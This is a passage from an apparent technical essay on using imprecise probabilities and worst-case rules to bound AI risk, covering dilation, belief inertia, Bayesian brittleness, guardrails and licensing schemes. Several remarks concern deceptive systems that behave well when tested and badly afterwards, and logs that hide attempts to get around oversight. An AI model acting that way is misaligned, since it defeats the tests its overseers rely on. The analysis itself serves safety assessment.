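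Some defenders of ranges accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. In Peter Walley's theory, as Troffaes explains it, you incur a sure loss only if you would pay more for a collection of gambles than it could return. Someone who refuses A and B has paid nothing, so she passes up a sure gain but does not incur a sure loss. Isaac Levi agreed that she need not choose as if the same probability applied to both bets. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it. The distinction between missing a gain and incurring a loss probably matters less to a regulator than to a gambler, because the benefits a regulator blocks are losses to somebody.

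A better reply for Γ-maximin is that she should think ahead. If she has taken A, adding B guarantees her $5, whereas A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5, so she will take B. If she has refused A, she will refuse B too and end up with nothing. She is therefore choosing between $5 and nothing when she decides about A, so she takes A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted this and withdrew his criticism of Γ-maximin, crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. The reply also avoids his objection to the third proposal, because she treats B differently only when she already holds A, and B then has different consequences for her.

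This works only if she expects to be offered B. If she doesn't, she refuses A and then B as well. The correction also does not affect Elga's case against more permissive rules, such as E-admissibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) defends those rules by arguing that Elga's reasoning would prove too much, because it would also show that no two goods are ever incommensurable.

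### A test that widens the range

Elga's correction mentions another odd result, that Γ-maximin sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. This can happen because evidence sometimes widens a range of probabilities, an effect statisticians call dilation.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and hides it. There is also an unrelated event, X, about which you know nothing, so your probability for it, x, could be anything from 0 to 1. A friend who knows both outcomes tells you only whether they match, meaning that the coin landed heads and X happened, or it landed tails and X didn't. The probability of a match is 1/2 whatever x is. By Bayes' theorem,

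P(heads | match) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x  and  P(heads | no match) = 1 − x

Your probability of heads was exactly 1/2, and now it ranges from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if your friend had given the other answer.

A safety test can have the same effect. Suppose records show that exactly 1% of a factory's systems have a dangerous flaw. A perfectly accurate test exists, but somebody may have swapped the labels "pass" and "fail", and the regulator can say only that the probability of a swap is between 0.01 and 0.9.

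| | Lowest probability of a flaw | Highest probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After a "pass" | 0.0001 | 0.083 |
| After a "fail" | 0.001 | 0.5 |

The upper probability rises whatever the test result. Suppose a licence brings $1 billion in benefits and a flaw costs $50 billion, so licensing is worthwhile if the probability of a flaw is below 0.02. Without the test, the regulator grants a licence with an expected value of $500 million. If she sees the result and then applies Γ-maximin to her updated range, she always refuses the licence. She should therefore be willing to pay almost $500 million to avoid seeing the result. Someone with a single prior would never do this, because, as I. J. Good showed in 1967, free information can't lower her expected value.

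Defenders of credal sets answer that the evidence is ambiguous, so the range should widen. "Pass" is reassuring if the labels are probably correct and alarming if they are probably swapped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the credal set to a committee whose members agree about the coin but not about X. Each member updates correctly, and their probabilities end up far apart, as they did for the two people in Nielsen and Stewart's coin example.

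The philosopher Roger White objected that if you know your range will be 0 to 1 whatever you learn, it should be 0 to 1 already. The reply is that the range leaves out part of what you believe. The priors that make heads more likely after a match make tails more likely after a mismatch, so the two sets of probabilities differ even though their ranges are the same. In the factory example, the prior with a 0.9 probability of a swap gives a flaw probability of 0.083 after a "pass" and 0.001 after a "fail".

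This seems right about belief. It means that the range in a safety bound can widen after a test even if the system is no worse than anyone thought. The range may have widened only because people disagree about what the result means. A regulator who sees only the two endpoints can't tell whether that has happened, so she should ask for the assumptions behind each one. In this case she could then easily remove the ambiguity by running the test on a system she knows is flawed.

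### Plans that don't survive the evidence

Suppose instead that the regulator has to choose a policy before the test. She has four to choose from:

| Policy | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| License whatever the result | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
| License only after a "pass" | −$0.34 billion | $0.98 billion |
| License only after a "fail" | −$0.48 billion | $0.84 billion |
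| Never license | 0 | 0 |

Γ-maximin selects the first policy. But if the result is then "pass", the lowest expected value of a licence is −$3.2 billion, so she refuses it. She has reversed her plan although nothing unexpected has happened, which economists call dynamic inconsistency. When she made the plan, any prior that made "pass" bad news also made "fail" good news, so the two cases offset each other. Once she knows the result, she judges it by the prior that is worst for that result alone, and the other case no longer offsets it.

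In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed how to prevent such reversals by enlarging the set of priors. The enlarged set also contains priors that combine parts of different original priors, such as the probability of a "pass" from one, the probabilities given a "pass" from a second and the probabilities given a "fail" from a third. The worst case before the test can then be a prior under which the labels are probably swapped if the system passes and probably correct if it fails. With this set, deciding in advance and deciding step by step always give the same answer.

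The drawback is extra caution. In the factory example, the probability of a flaw before the test widens from 0.01 to a range of 0.0001 to 0.46, which makes the regulator's bound 46 times higher. She now refuses from the start, so she is consistent, but she no longer uses the one thing she knew for certain, that 1% of the systems are flawed.

She could also keep the original set, announce her policy before the test and stick to it. Elga doubts that a rational person has any reason to follow a plan if she loses nothing by breaking it. Public bodies can penalize breaking the policy, for example by writing it into a contract. Even so, if a system had just failed its test and had an upper probability of 0.5, it would be hard to defend licensing it on the grounds that the policy had looked sound a week earlier.

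### The dispute over ambiguity aversion

In 2009 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that consequences like these count against treating ambiguity aversion as rational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their explanation of Ellsberg's urns, a person who offers you a bet in everyday life probably has some advantage over you, so people learn to distrust odds that somebody could have manipulated. People then carry this habit over to an experiment where it doesn't apply. On this view the choices don't reveal a set of priors, and an ordinary model of a two-player game can explain them.

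Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same year that the odd behaviour reflects a trade-off between information and commitment. Information still has value to someone who dislikes ambiguity, but it also lets her depart from her plan. The factory example fits his account, because a regulator who could bind herself to the first policy would lose nothing by seeing the result. A regulator who can't would pay to avoid seeing it only because she expects to overrule herself afterwards.

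Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agreed with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories had failed to show Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. He proposed that people should aim for robust choices rather than simply avoid ambiguity. Robust choices depend on context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. He argued that ambiguity aversion emerges as a "semi-rational" response if these conditions are imposed anyway.

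Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation undermines worst-case safety rules less than it undermines economic theory, because in safety work somebody often can manipulate the odds. A developer can choose which tests to report, and a deceptive system can choose when to behave well. Even someone with a single prior may then reasonably assume the worst about an opponent's choices. This argument would not justify assuming the worst about the weather or the chemistry of a new compound, which nobody chooses.

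Another objection is that it is harder to reward people for honestly reporting a range of probabilities than a single one. A common penalty for forecasts, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone with a single probability minimizes their expected penalty by reporting it. In 2012 Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no single-number penalty gives people with ranges the same incentive to report their ranges. They also found a score with several parts, compared in order of priority, that does provide this incentive for forecasters who use Γ-maximin.

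For safety bounds, this matters less than it might seem. A forecaster who wants to keep her worst expected Brier penalty as low as possible, and whose range is 0.001 to 0.25, will report 0.25. The penalty fails to reveal the bottom of her range, but it does reveal the top, which is the bound. (This holds only if the top of the range is no higher than 0.5. With a range of 0.1 to 0.8 she would report 0.5.)

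### When a check can only accept or reject

Many safety checks involve only one decision. In Salako and Muhammad's account of conservative software assessment, the assessor either accepts or rejects the software. The value of accepting is the unknown probability that the software will handle its next m demands without failing, and the value of rejecting is fixed at the lowest such probability she would tolerate.

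Most of the objections don't apply to this decision, because she has no second bet to combine with the first and, since she decides after all the evidence is in, no plan to reverse. She also doesn't need the axiom of uncertainty aversion. Since rejecting has a known value, Γ-maximin accepts exactly when every prior in the set favours accepting or is indifferent. Someone who thought Γ-maximin irrational in general could still adopt that rule by treating rejection as the default and requiring unanimity to depart from it.

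The defence fails if the value of refusing is also uncertain. Suppose one prior gives an expected loss of $10 billion from licensing a system and none from refusing it, while another gives none from licensing and $9 billion from refusing, because the system might have stopped a pandemic. Under Γ-maximin the regulator refuses, because the worst expected loss is smaller that way. But the two figures come from different priors, so neither prior supports that comparison, and a small change to either figure would reverse the decision. Requiring unanimity among the priors doesn't help either, unless the regulator has some other reason to treat refusal as the default.

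Dilation also remains a problem, because running another test can turn an acceptance into a rejection whatever the result. An assessor who can choose when to stop testing would then have a reason to stop early.

Elga's problem returns when a system checks many actions one after another. For example, an AI might manage a power grid that can handle a surplus or shortage of one unit of power but blacks out if the imbalance is larger. Tonight the grid will have one unit too many if it is windy and one too few if it is calm, and the probability of wind is between 0.1 and 0.8. The AI proposes to start a generator that adds one unit and to connect a factory that uses one.

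| Action | Blackout if | Highest probability of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Start the generator only | Windy | 0.8 |
| Connect the factory only | Calm | 0.9 |
| Do both | Never | 0 |

A guardrail that checks the actions separately, with a limit of 1%, blocks both of them, although together they are as safe as doing nothing. The credal set isn't the main cause, because a guardrail using any single probability of wind between 0.1 and 0.8 would also block both. Using a single probability would make a difference only if the limit were very loose. Under any one probability the two blackout risks add up to 1, so at least one action would pass a limit of 50%, whereas the worst cases add up to 1.7 and neither action would pass.

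The remedy is to evaluate the whole plan, which is also how Γ-maximin survives Elga's argument. If the AI submits both actions together, and the grid's controls carry them out at the same time, the guardrail can determine that the plan is safe. Checking combinations gets harder as the number of actions grows, since 20 proposed actions can form more than a million combinations. Evaluating the whole plan also doesn't help if the AI identifies the option of connecting the factory only after the guardrail has blocked the generator.

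### Known risks

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, October 2026) makes the opposite criticism of the rules for credal sets, that they are not cautious enough. Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all guard against ignorance of the true probabilities, but each still averages over outcomes. All three can therefore accept a severe risk if it is well understood and the usual result is good enough to make up for it.

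Their example is a simulated car that has to reach a destination. The short route crosses three hazardous squares, and the long route avoids them. The short route scores better on average, but the car crashes on about 27% of drives, which would mean a risk of about 10% at each square. If the planner has plenty of data on the squares, its credal set shrinks almost to a single probability. It then takes the short route under Γ-maximin, just as it would under ordinary expected value.

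Löhr and colleagues propose judging an option by its bad outcomes. They start from conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Their rule counts only the part of each loss that exceeds a threshold, and minimises the highest expected excess under any distribution in the credal set. They compared three planners that learned from a fixed set of past drives. The first maximised expected reward using the observed crash frequencies, and it always took the short route. The second used the same frequencies but focused on the worst outcomes. It also took the short route as long as the data contained no crashes, because it estimated the risk as zero and so had no bad outcomes to focus on. The third used the credal set and the new rule, and it never crashed, whatever the amount of data.

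The experiment shows that a focus on bad outcomes is not enough when data are scarce. It bears less directly on Γ-maximin, because none of the three planners used a credal set with ordinary expected values. The criticism of Γ-maximin rests instead on the argument about well-known risks, which is sound but limited. A defender of expected value could reply that if a 27% chance of a crash is unacceptable, the designers set the penalty for a crash too low. With a high enough penalty, the long route would also have the better expected value.

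A regulator who sets a limit on the probability of harm doesn't have this problem, because a 27% risk exceeds a 1% limit whatever the benefits. The problem does arise if she weighs the upper probability of harm against the benefits, as in the licensing examples. If a system had benefits of $400 billion and a well-established 27% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, she would license it under Γ-maximin.

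## How conservative the guarantees would be

A regulator who decides by the worst case can be consistent and still get bounds so high that she never licenses anything. How high the bounds are depends mostly on what the parties agree on before testing starts.

### When the parties agree on nothing

Suppose a system is either sound or has a flaw that makes it fail once in a thousand runs, and the credal set contains every prior probability of a flaw strictly between 0 and 1. Ten thousand clean tests divide everyone's odds of a flaw by about 22,000. That would satisfy most people, but someone who began at 0.999999 is still 98% sure of the flaw. Another 10,000 clean tests would change her mind. But the set also contains a prior of 1 − 10⁻¹², and someone who began there is still more than 99.9% sure after all 20,000. However long testing continues, some prior in the set is close enough to 1 to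 leave the flaw almost certain, so the upper probability of a flaw stays at 1.

Philosophers call this belief inertia. The tests change every prior in the set, but the range of probabilities the set covers stays the same. The problem is most awkward for people who adopted credal sets because they wanted their beliefs to reflect only the evidence. Roger White raised it in 2010, and Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, used it to argue against the view that the set should include every prior compatible with the evidence. According to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, the ways of avoiding inertia seem to create new conflicts with that view. An assessor who drops the priors that cause the inertia so that she can learn appears to be going beyond her evidence.

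Others think inertia is avoidable. Bradley (2022, *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*) argues that a large class of credal sets doesn't suffer from it, and Moss (2020, *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*) tries to solve it by constraining the set as a whole.

Safety assessors can be less strict about this than philosophers, because very little agreement about the prior is enough to let them learn from tests again. If everyone accepts that the prior for "flawed" is at most 0.999, about 18,400 clean tests bring the upper probability below 0.00001. That is only 8,000 more tests than a ceiling of 0.25 would require.

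That calculation assumes that everyone agrees on how often a flawed system fails. If they don't, they can limit how much weight a prior carries against the test results. In 1996 Peter Walley proposed a set of priors that each count for no more than s observations. After n clean tests, the highest probability that the next run fails is s/(n + s). With s = 2, a thousand clean tests lower it from 1 to 0.002, although the parties began with no agreement about the failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor only needs some confidence above zero that the engineers met their goal.

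But none of these agreements helps against a deceptive system that passes every test. If the prior probability of such a system is capped at 0.999, the bound stays at 0.999 no matter how many tests it passes.

### How many miles without a death

Self-driving cars provide the best worked example of how much evidence such a guarantee would require. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Researchers at the RAND Corporation used a frequentist test, which needs no prior, to calculate that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as those drivers.

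In 2020, Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. They assumed the engineers aimed to make the car 100 times safer than a human driver, and asked how confident the assessor was, before any road testing, that the car met that goal.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Fatality-free miles needed to show it is as safe as a human |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 69 million |
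| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| No prior (RAND) | 275 million |

The figure for 0.5 follows from their formula. The conservative method therefore needs fewer miles than RAND's whenever the assessor is more than about 50% confident in the engineers. Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles at the time, so 69 million was a realistic target. An assessor might have 0.9 confidence if, for example, a simple backup system could bring the car to a safe stop and engineers had verified it by conventional methods.

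The saving depends on claiming much less than the engineers aimed for. To show that the fatality rate is within 10% of their goal, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need about 69 billion miles without a fatality, compared with 25 billion under RAND's method.

Fatalities make the difference much larger. Suppose a fleet has had 43 fatalities, and its owner wants to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative method 79 billion. The assessor has said only that a car that meets the goal has a fatality rate somewhere between one in 10¹⁵ miles and one in 9 billion. The imaginary opponent puts all her confidence at the lowest rate in that range, where even one fatality would be almost impossible, so each fatality must be offset by a great many miles without one.

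AI developers replace their systems every few months, so they would also need to know how much of a clean record carries over to a new version. If the old car has driven its 69 million clean miles, the number of extra miles the new car needs depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
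| 1 | None |
| 0.99 | 19 million |
| 0.8 | 170 million |

When the assessor is 0.8 confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, it still needs more miles than the old one did, because she never said directly how likely the new version is to meet the engineers' goal. If her confidence were only 0.1, no number of clean miles would be enough.

A longer record for the old version of the car helps at first but eventually weakens the guarantee for the new one. The worst-case prior gives some probability to the old car being extremely safe and the new one not, and that possibility gains weight as the old car drives more clean miles.

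### What a coarse record hides

These calculations treat every failure alike. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that this can make a supposedly conservative claim far too optimistic. Its example is a monitor in a self-driving car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a miss). A coarse log records each failure but not its type.

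In their example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails on no more than about one decision in 9 billion. She is also sure that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. With the coarse log, she can return to 95% confidence in her earlier claim after roughly 10 billion more correct decisions. If the log records the type of failure, she needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many.

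The extra detail makes the assessor more cautious because she hasn't ruled out that good monitors almost never make one type of error. Suppose the failure was a miss. If good monitors fail almost entirely through false alarms, a miss is strong evidence that this monitor isn't good. The opponent can't make this argument from the coarse log, which doesn't record the type of failure. If the assessor has set a minimum only for the total failure rate, and not for each type, one failure of known type permanently reduces her worst-case confidence to zero.

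An assessor can still be conservative when the log doesn't record which of the two types each failure was. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the bound for every possible split and reporting the least favourable result. The missing detail makes no difference if there have been no failures, but it would matter a great deal for an AI laboratory whose logs didn't separate ordinary mistakes from attempts to get around oversight.

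They also examine what happens if the assessor isn't sure that the monitor's decisions are independent of one another. Even if her doubt is small, her worst-case confidence rises at first as clean results come in, then falls and tends to zero. This happens because she would expect a very long clean run from an excellent monitor, but also from a mediocre one that has met only easy conditions, such as months of dry weather.

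### When a tiny change moves the answer

The assessors so far have disagreed widely about their priors. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, proved that under some conditions a disagreement too small to notice can matter just as much, because two people with almost identical models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

In their simplest example, you want to know the average of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Your model is a family of curves describing how the quantity might vary, from concentrated near 0 to concentrated near 1, and you treat them all as equally likely. After a single, very precise reading of 0.5, your estimate of the average stays at 0.5.

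A colleague uses your model, except that all her curves other than the 0.1% most concentrated near 1 are a billion times lower than yours in an extremely narrow gap at 0.5. Before the reading, she also estimates the average at about 0.5. After a reading inside the gap, her estimate jumps to nearly 1, because under her model that reading is almost impossible unless one of the exceptional curves is correct. Another colleague, with gaps in all the curves except those closest to 0, ends up near 0. The gaps can be as narrow as you like, provided that the reading is more precise than the gap is wide.

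The general theorem covers any model in which the probability of each particular reading shrinks to zero as the readings become more precise, which is true of most models of continuous quantities. Suppose an analyst accepts every prior within a small total variation distance of her own. If the readings are precise enough, the posterior estimates from those priors cover at least the whole range of values that her own prior allowed. Choosing a smaller nonzero distance or collecting more data doesn't help. If the quantity were the probability of harm and her prior allowed anything from 0 to 1, her bound would be vacuous.

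Agreement on a few summary figures doesn't prevent this. Suppose everyone agrees only that the quantity's average is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so they all estimate it at 0.5. By a formula from Owhadi and colleagues, after one reading accurate to a millionth, the highest estimate that fits this agreement is at least 0.9. More agreement helps. If they also agreed about the averages of the quantity's square, cube and so on up to the tenth power, the formula would guarantee a figure that high only for readings accurate to about 10⁻⁴⁴, which no instrument could take.

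One objection is that nobody would hold such a prior, because it has a gap exactly where the reading happened to fall. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in robust Bayesian analysis always depends on the data. This is fair, since the opponent in conservative Bayesian inference also chooses a prior after seeing the results. But the people who disagree about AI risk stated their priors in advance, and none of them put a gap around a future test result. A regulator would therefore do better to build the credal set from priors that people actually hold than to include every prior within some distance of them.

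Another objection is that these priors make the observed data extremely improbable, so a rule could exclude them. Owhadi and colleagues tried a rule that requires every model to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. In their example, the highest probability of the event in question is 0.5 before the data arrive. With α = 1, it stays at 0.5, because all the models predict the data equally well and so nothing is learned. With α = 2 it rises to 0.8, and with α = 10 to 0.99. If the rule applies to each reading separately, even a 1% tolerance accumulates, and the highest probability reaches 0.88 after 100 readings and nearly 1 after 1,000. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

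Safety assessors can avoid most of this brittleness. Bayesian inference is robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes, so a bound based on passes and failures isn't brittle in this sense. Owhadi and colleagues also suggest rounding the data and using simpler models. Assessors could also measure the distance between priors by relative entropy, which gives narrower neighbourhoods. People with nearby priors would then usually reach similar answers across the data they might have seen. For a given set of data, though, their answers can still become increasingly sensitive to the prior as the data accumulate.

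Rounding simplifies the analysis but can hide important details, as it did when the monitor's log was reduced to the fact that the monitor had failed. The sensible compromise is probably to record everything relevant to the harm and round off the rest.

### Many steps

A modest range of probabilities for each step becomes proportionally much wider over a long task. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) describes a programming language for models that contain both known and unknown probabilities. The work was partly funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, whose thesis calls for a language of this kind. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must make two successful moves to reach its goal. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so the robot reaches its goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. If it needed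 ten independent moves, the range would be 0.006 to 0.35. The upper bound is 1.5 times the lower bound for one move and 58 times the lower bound for ten.

Even a high guarantee per step becomes weak over a long task, because the chances of failure accumulate, as errors in a world model do. A guarantee of 0.999 per step falls to 0.37 over 1,000 steps. To guarantee 99% over the whole task, a developer would need about 0.99999 per step. By the rule of three, showing that from testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

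Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, measured how far such a guarantee can fall below actual performance. They built a shield, a kind of guardrail, for agents whose sensors sometimes misread the situation. The shield uses confidence intervals for how often each misreading occurs and tracks every belief about the agent's true position that fits those intervals. It allows an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under all of those beliefs. In their simulations, this guarantees safety over H steps with probability at least βᴴ if the intervals are correct.

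They ran 200 trials at each setting on several tasks, including steering an aircraft along a taxiway and crossing a grid with obstacles.

| Task | Steps | β | Guaranteed chance of no failure | Observed share with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 20 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Taxiing | 20 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Obstacles | 25 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Obstacles | 25 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

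The guarantee is correct in every row but says little about how the agent will perform. It assumes that every step carries the highest risk the shield allows, whereas most real steps are safer than that. (The observed figures also include runs that ended early because the shield blocked every action.)

The method of calculation can itself widen the range. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you are playing to win or to lose. You then toss a second coin, whose bias nobody knows. If it lands tails, you win $10 in the first case and lose $10 in the second. If it lands heads, you neither win nor lose anything. Your expected gain is zero whatever the bias. But a program that works out the range for each case separately and then averages them gets −$5 to +$5, because it lets the second coin have a different bias in each case. Liell-Cock and Staton's language keeps track of which unknowns are the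 same, so it can get the exact answer.

Exact answers take much more computation as the number of unknowns grows. The program checks every combination of extreme values, about a million for 20 unknowns. No known method is fast in general, because the problem is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle). Separate ranges are much quicker to compute and never too narrow, but they can be much wider than necessary.

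An unknown probability may also have no effect on the result. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another door that he knows has no prize behind it. If the contestant picked the right door, the host has two doors to choose from, and nobody knows which he prefers. Switching wins with probability 2/3 whichever he prefers. A developer should therefore calculate the bound for the whole task where possible, since multiplying separate worst cases can make an irrelevant uncertainty look serious.

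### Who chooses the set

People who can't agree on a prior may still agree on a credal set, because including someone else's prior doesn't require anyone to give up their own. But the safety bound is the highest probability of harm under any prior in the set, so the most worried person's prior determines it.

Adding someone with a prior of 0.99 to a set whose highest prior is 0.25 makes little difference if the tests can expose the flaw. The number of clean tests needed for a bound of 0.00001 rises from about 10,400 to 16,100. If the tests can't expose the flaw, the bound rises from 0.25 to 0.99, and more clean tests don't lower it. The dispute then becomes one about whose priors to include, and developers and their critics have reasons to want different answers.

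Engineers in other fields have formal procedures for making such choices. Salako and Muhammad cite the American nuclear risk assessments known as NUREG-1150, which used structured interviews to obtain probabilities from experts where data were scarce. These procedures are meant to make judgements transparent and reproducible, not to identify a single correct prior. If several values remain defensible, Salako and Muhammad advise repeating the calculation with each to see whether the conclusion changes.

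A regulator could also leave the priors to the developers and let them lose money if they are wrong. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) imagine a regulator who can observe only how a system behaves. She decides which patterns of behaviour are unacceptable and offers a menu of licences. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence. The licence limits how much the developer can earn, based on how well its system does in tests. The regulator sets the terms so that a developer with an unacceptable system can't expect to earn back the fee. She doesn't need a prior for how safe each system is, because developers will use their own beliefs to decide whether to apply.

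Singh and colleagues prove that some menu will deter every unacceptable system and attract every acceptable one if and only if the unacceptable patterns form a credal set, meaning a closed and convex set. Convexity matters because developers can mix systems. Suppose an AI is acceptable if it leaks data on fewer than 1% of runs and deletes files by mistake on fewer than 1%. System A leaks data on 1.2% of runs and never deletes files by mistake, while system B deletes files by mistake on 1.2% of runs and never leaks data. Neither is acceptable, but a service that sends each request to A or B with equal probability does each kind of harm on only 0.6% of runs, so it passes.

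No menu can attract this mixed service while deterring both A and B, because the service's expected earnings under any licence are the average of theirs. If neither A nor B can expect to earn back the fee, the mixture can't either. The regulator can make the rule enforceable by also banning every mixture of unacceptable systems, but she would then exclude an honest developer whose single system has the same two rates as the mixture, both 0.6%. Singh and colleagues regard mixing as a way of evading regulation without improving the models. That seems too harsh in this example, since the service's users face less of each harm than the rules allow.

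A single limit on the probability of harm avoids this problem, because any mixture of systems that exceed the limit also exceeds it. Checklists with several separate limits often still have the problem.

Under Singh and colleagues' scheme, the regulator still has to choose the credal set, but the set contains forbidden behaviours instead of priors about a particular system. Such a set may be easier to agree on politically, because it concerns what society will tolerate, not what is true. But the licences depend on behaviour that the regulator can observe. If a system behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, its developer could sincerely expect to profit from a licence, and the scheme would never really test the developer's prior.

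### Blocking safe actions

A wider set makes errors rarer but blocks more actions that would have been safe. In the exploding-bandit experiment, the most cautious guardrails prevented explosions mainly by refusing to play. Scarbro and Mangal measured this trade-off by comparing their worst-case shield with one that used a single best estimate of the sensor errors. A run counted as stuck if the shield blocked every available action. With each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures, the results were:

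| Task | Shield | Failed | Got stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Best estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing | Worst case | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacles | Best estimate | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacles | Worst case | 6% | 80% | 14% |

On the taxiing task, the worst-case shield had fewer failures and finished slightly more runs. On the obstacle task, it avoided 10 failures per 100 runs but got stuck 28 more times. That is worthwhile if a failure is more than 2.8 times as bad as getting stuck, which is surely true of a crash but might not be true of a dropped parcel. When the researchers instead chose the settings that let the most runs finish safely, shields that didn't cover the full worst case usually did better on both tasks.

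Extra caution didn't help on two other tasks. When the agent had to balance a pole and its sensors were nearly always right, it finished at least 97% of runs with every shield. In a task where the agent had to manage its fuel, the full worst-case calculation was too slow to run. A faster version that sampled possible beliefs prevented every failure at its safest setting, but it did so by leaving the agent stuck on every run. With a simple shield that used only the current sensor reading, the agent finished about 97% of runs.

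The benefit lost to caution also depends on how far the bound exceeds the true risk. Suppose each action brings a benefit of $1 and could cause $10,000 of harm, so it is worth taking if the probability of harm is below one in 10,000. If a guardrail's bound is typically 50 times the true risk, it will block an action whose true risk is one in 300,000. Blocking that action gives up $1 to avoid an expected loss of about 3 cents. If the harm were a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the same action would have an expected loss of over $3 million, and blocking it would be right even though the bound was 50 times too high.

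Blocking an action doesn't always lose its benefit, since a person can review the action and allow it. That is practical if the guardrail stops a few actions a day, but not if it stops 1% of a million actions. Stopping can also be dangerous. An aircraft that halts on a taxiway causes a delay, but a controller that halts while balancing a power grid could cause the blackout that halting was supposed to prevent. In narrow settings, such as Baheri and Wei's file system, caution may sacrifice very little.
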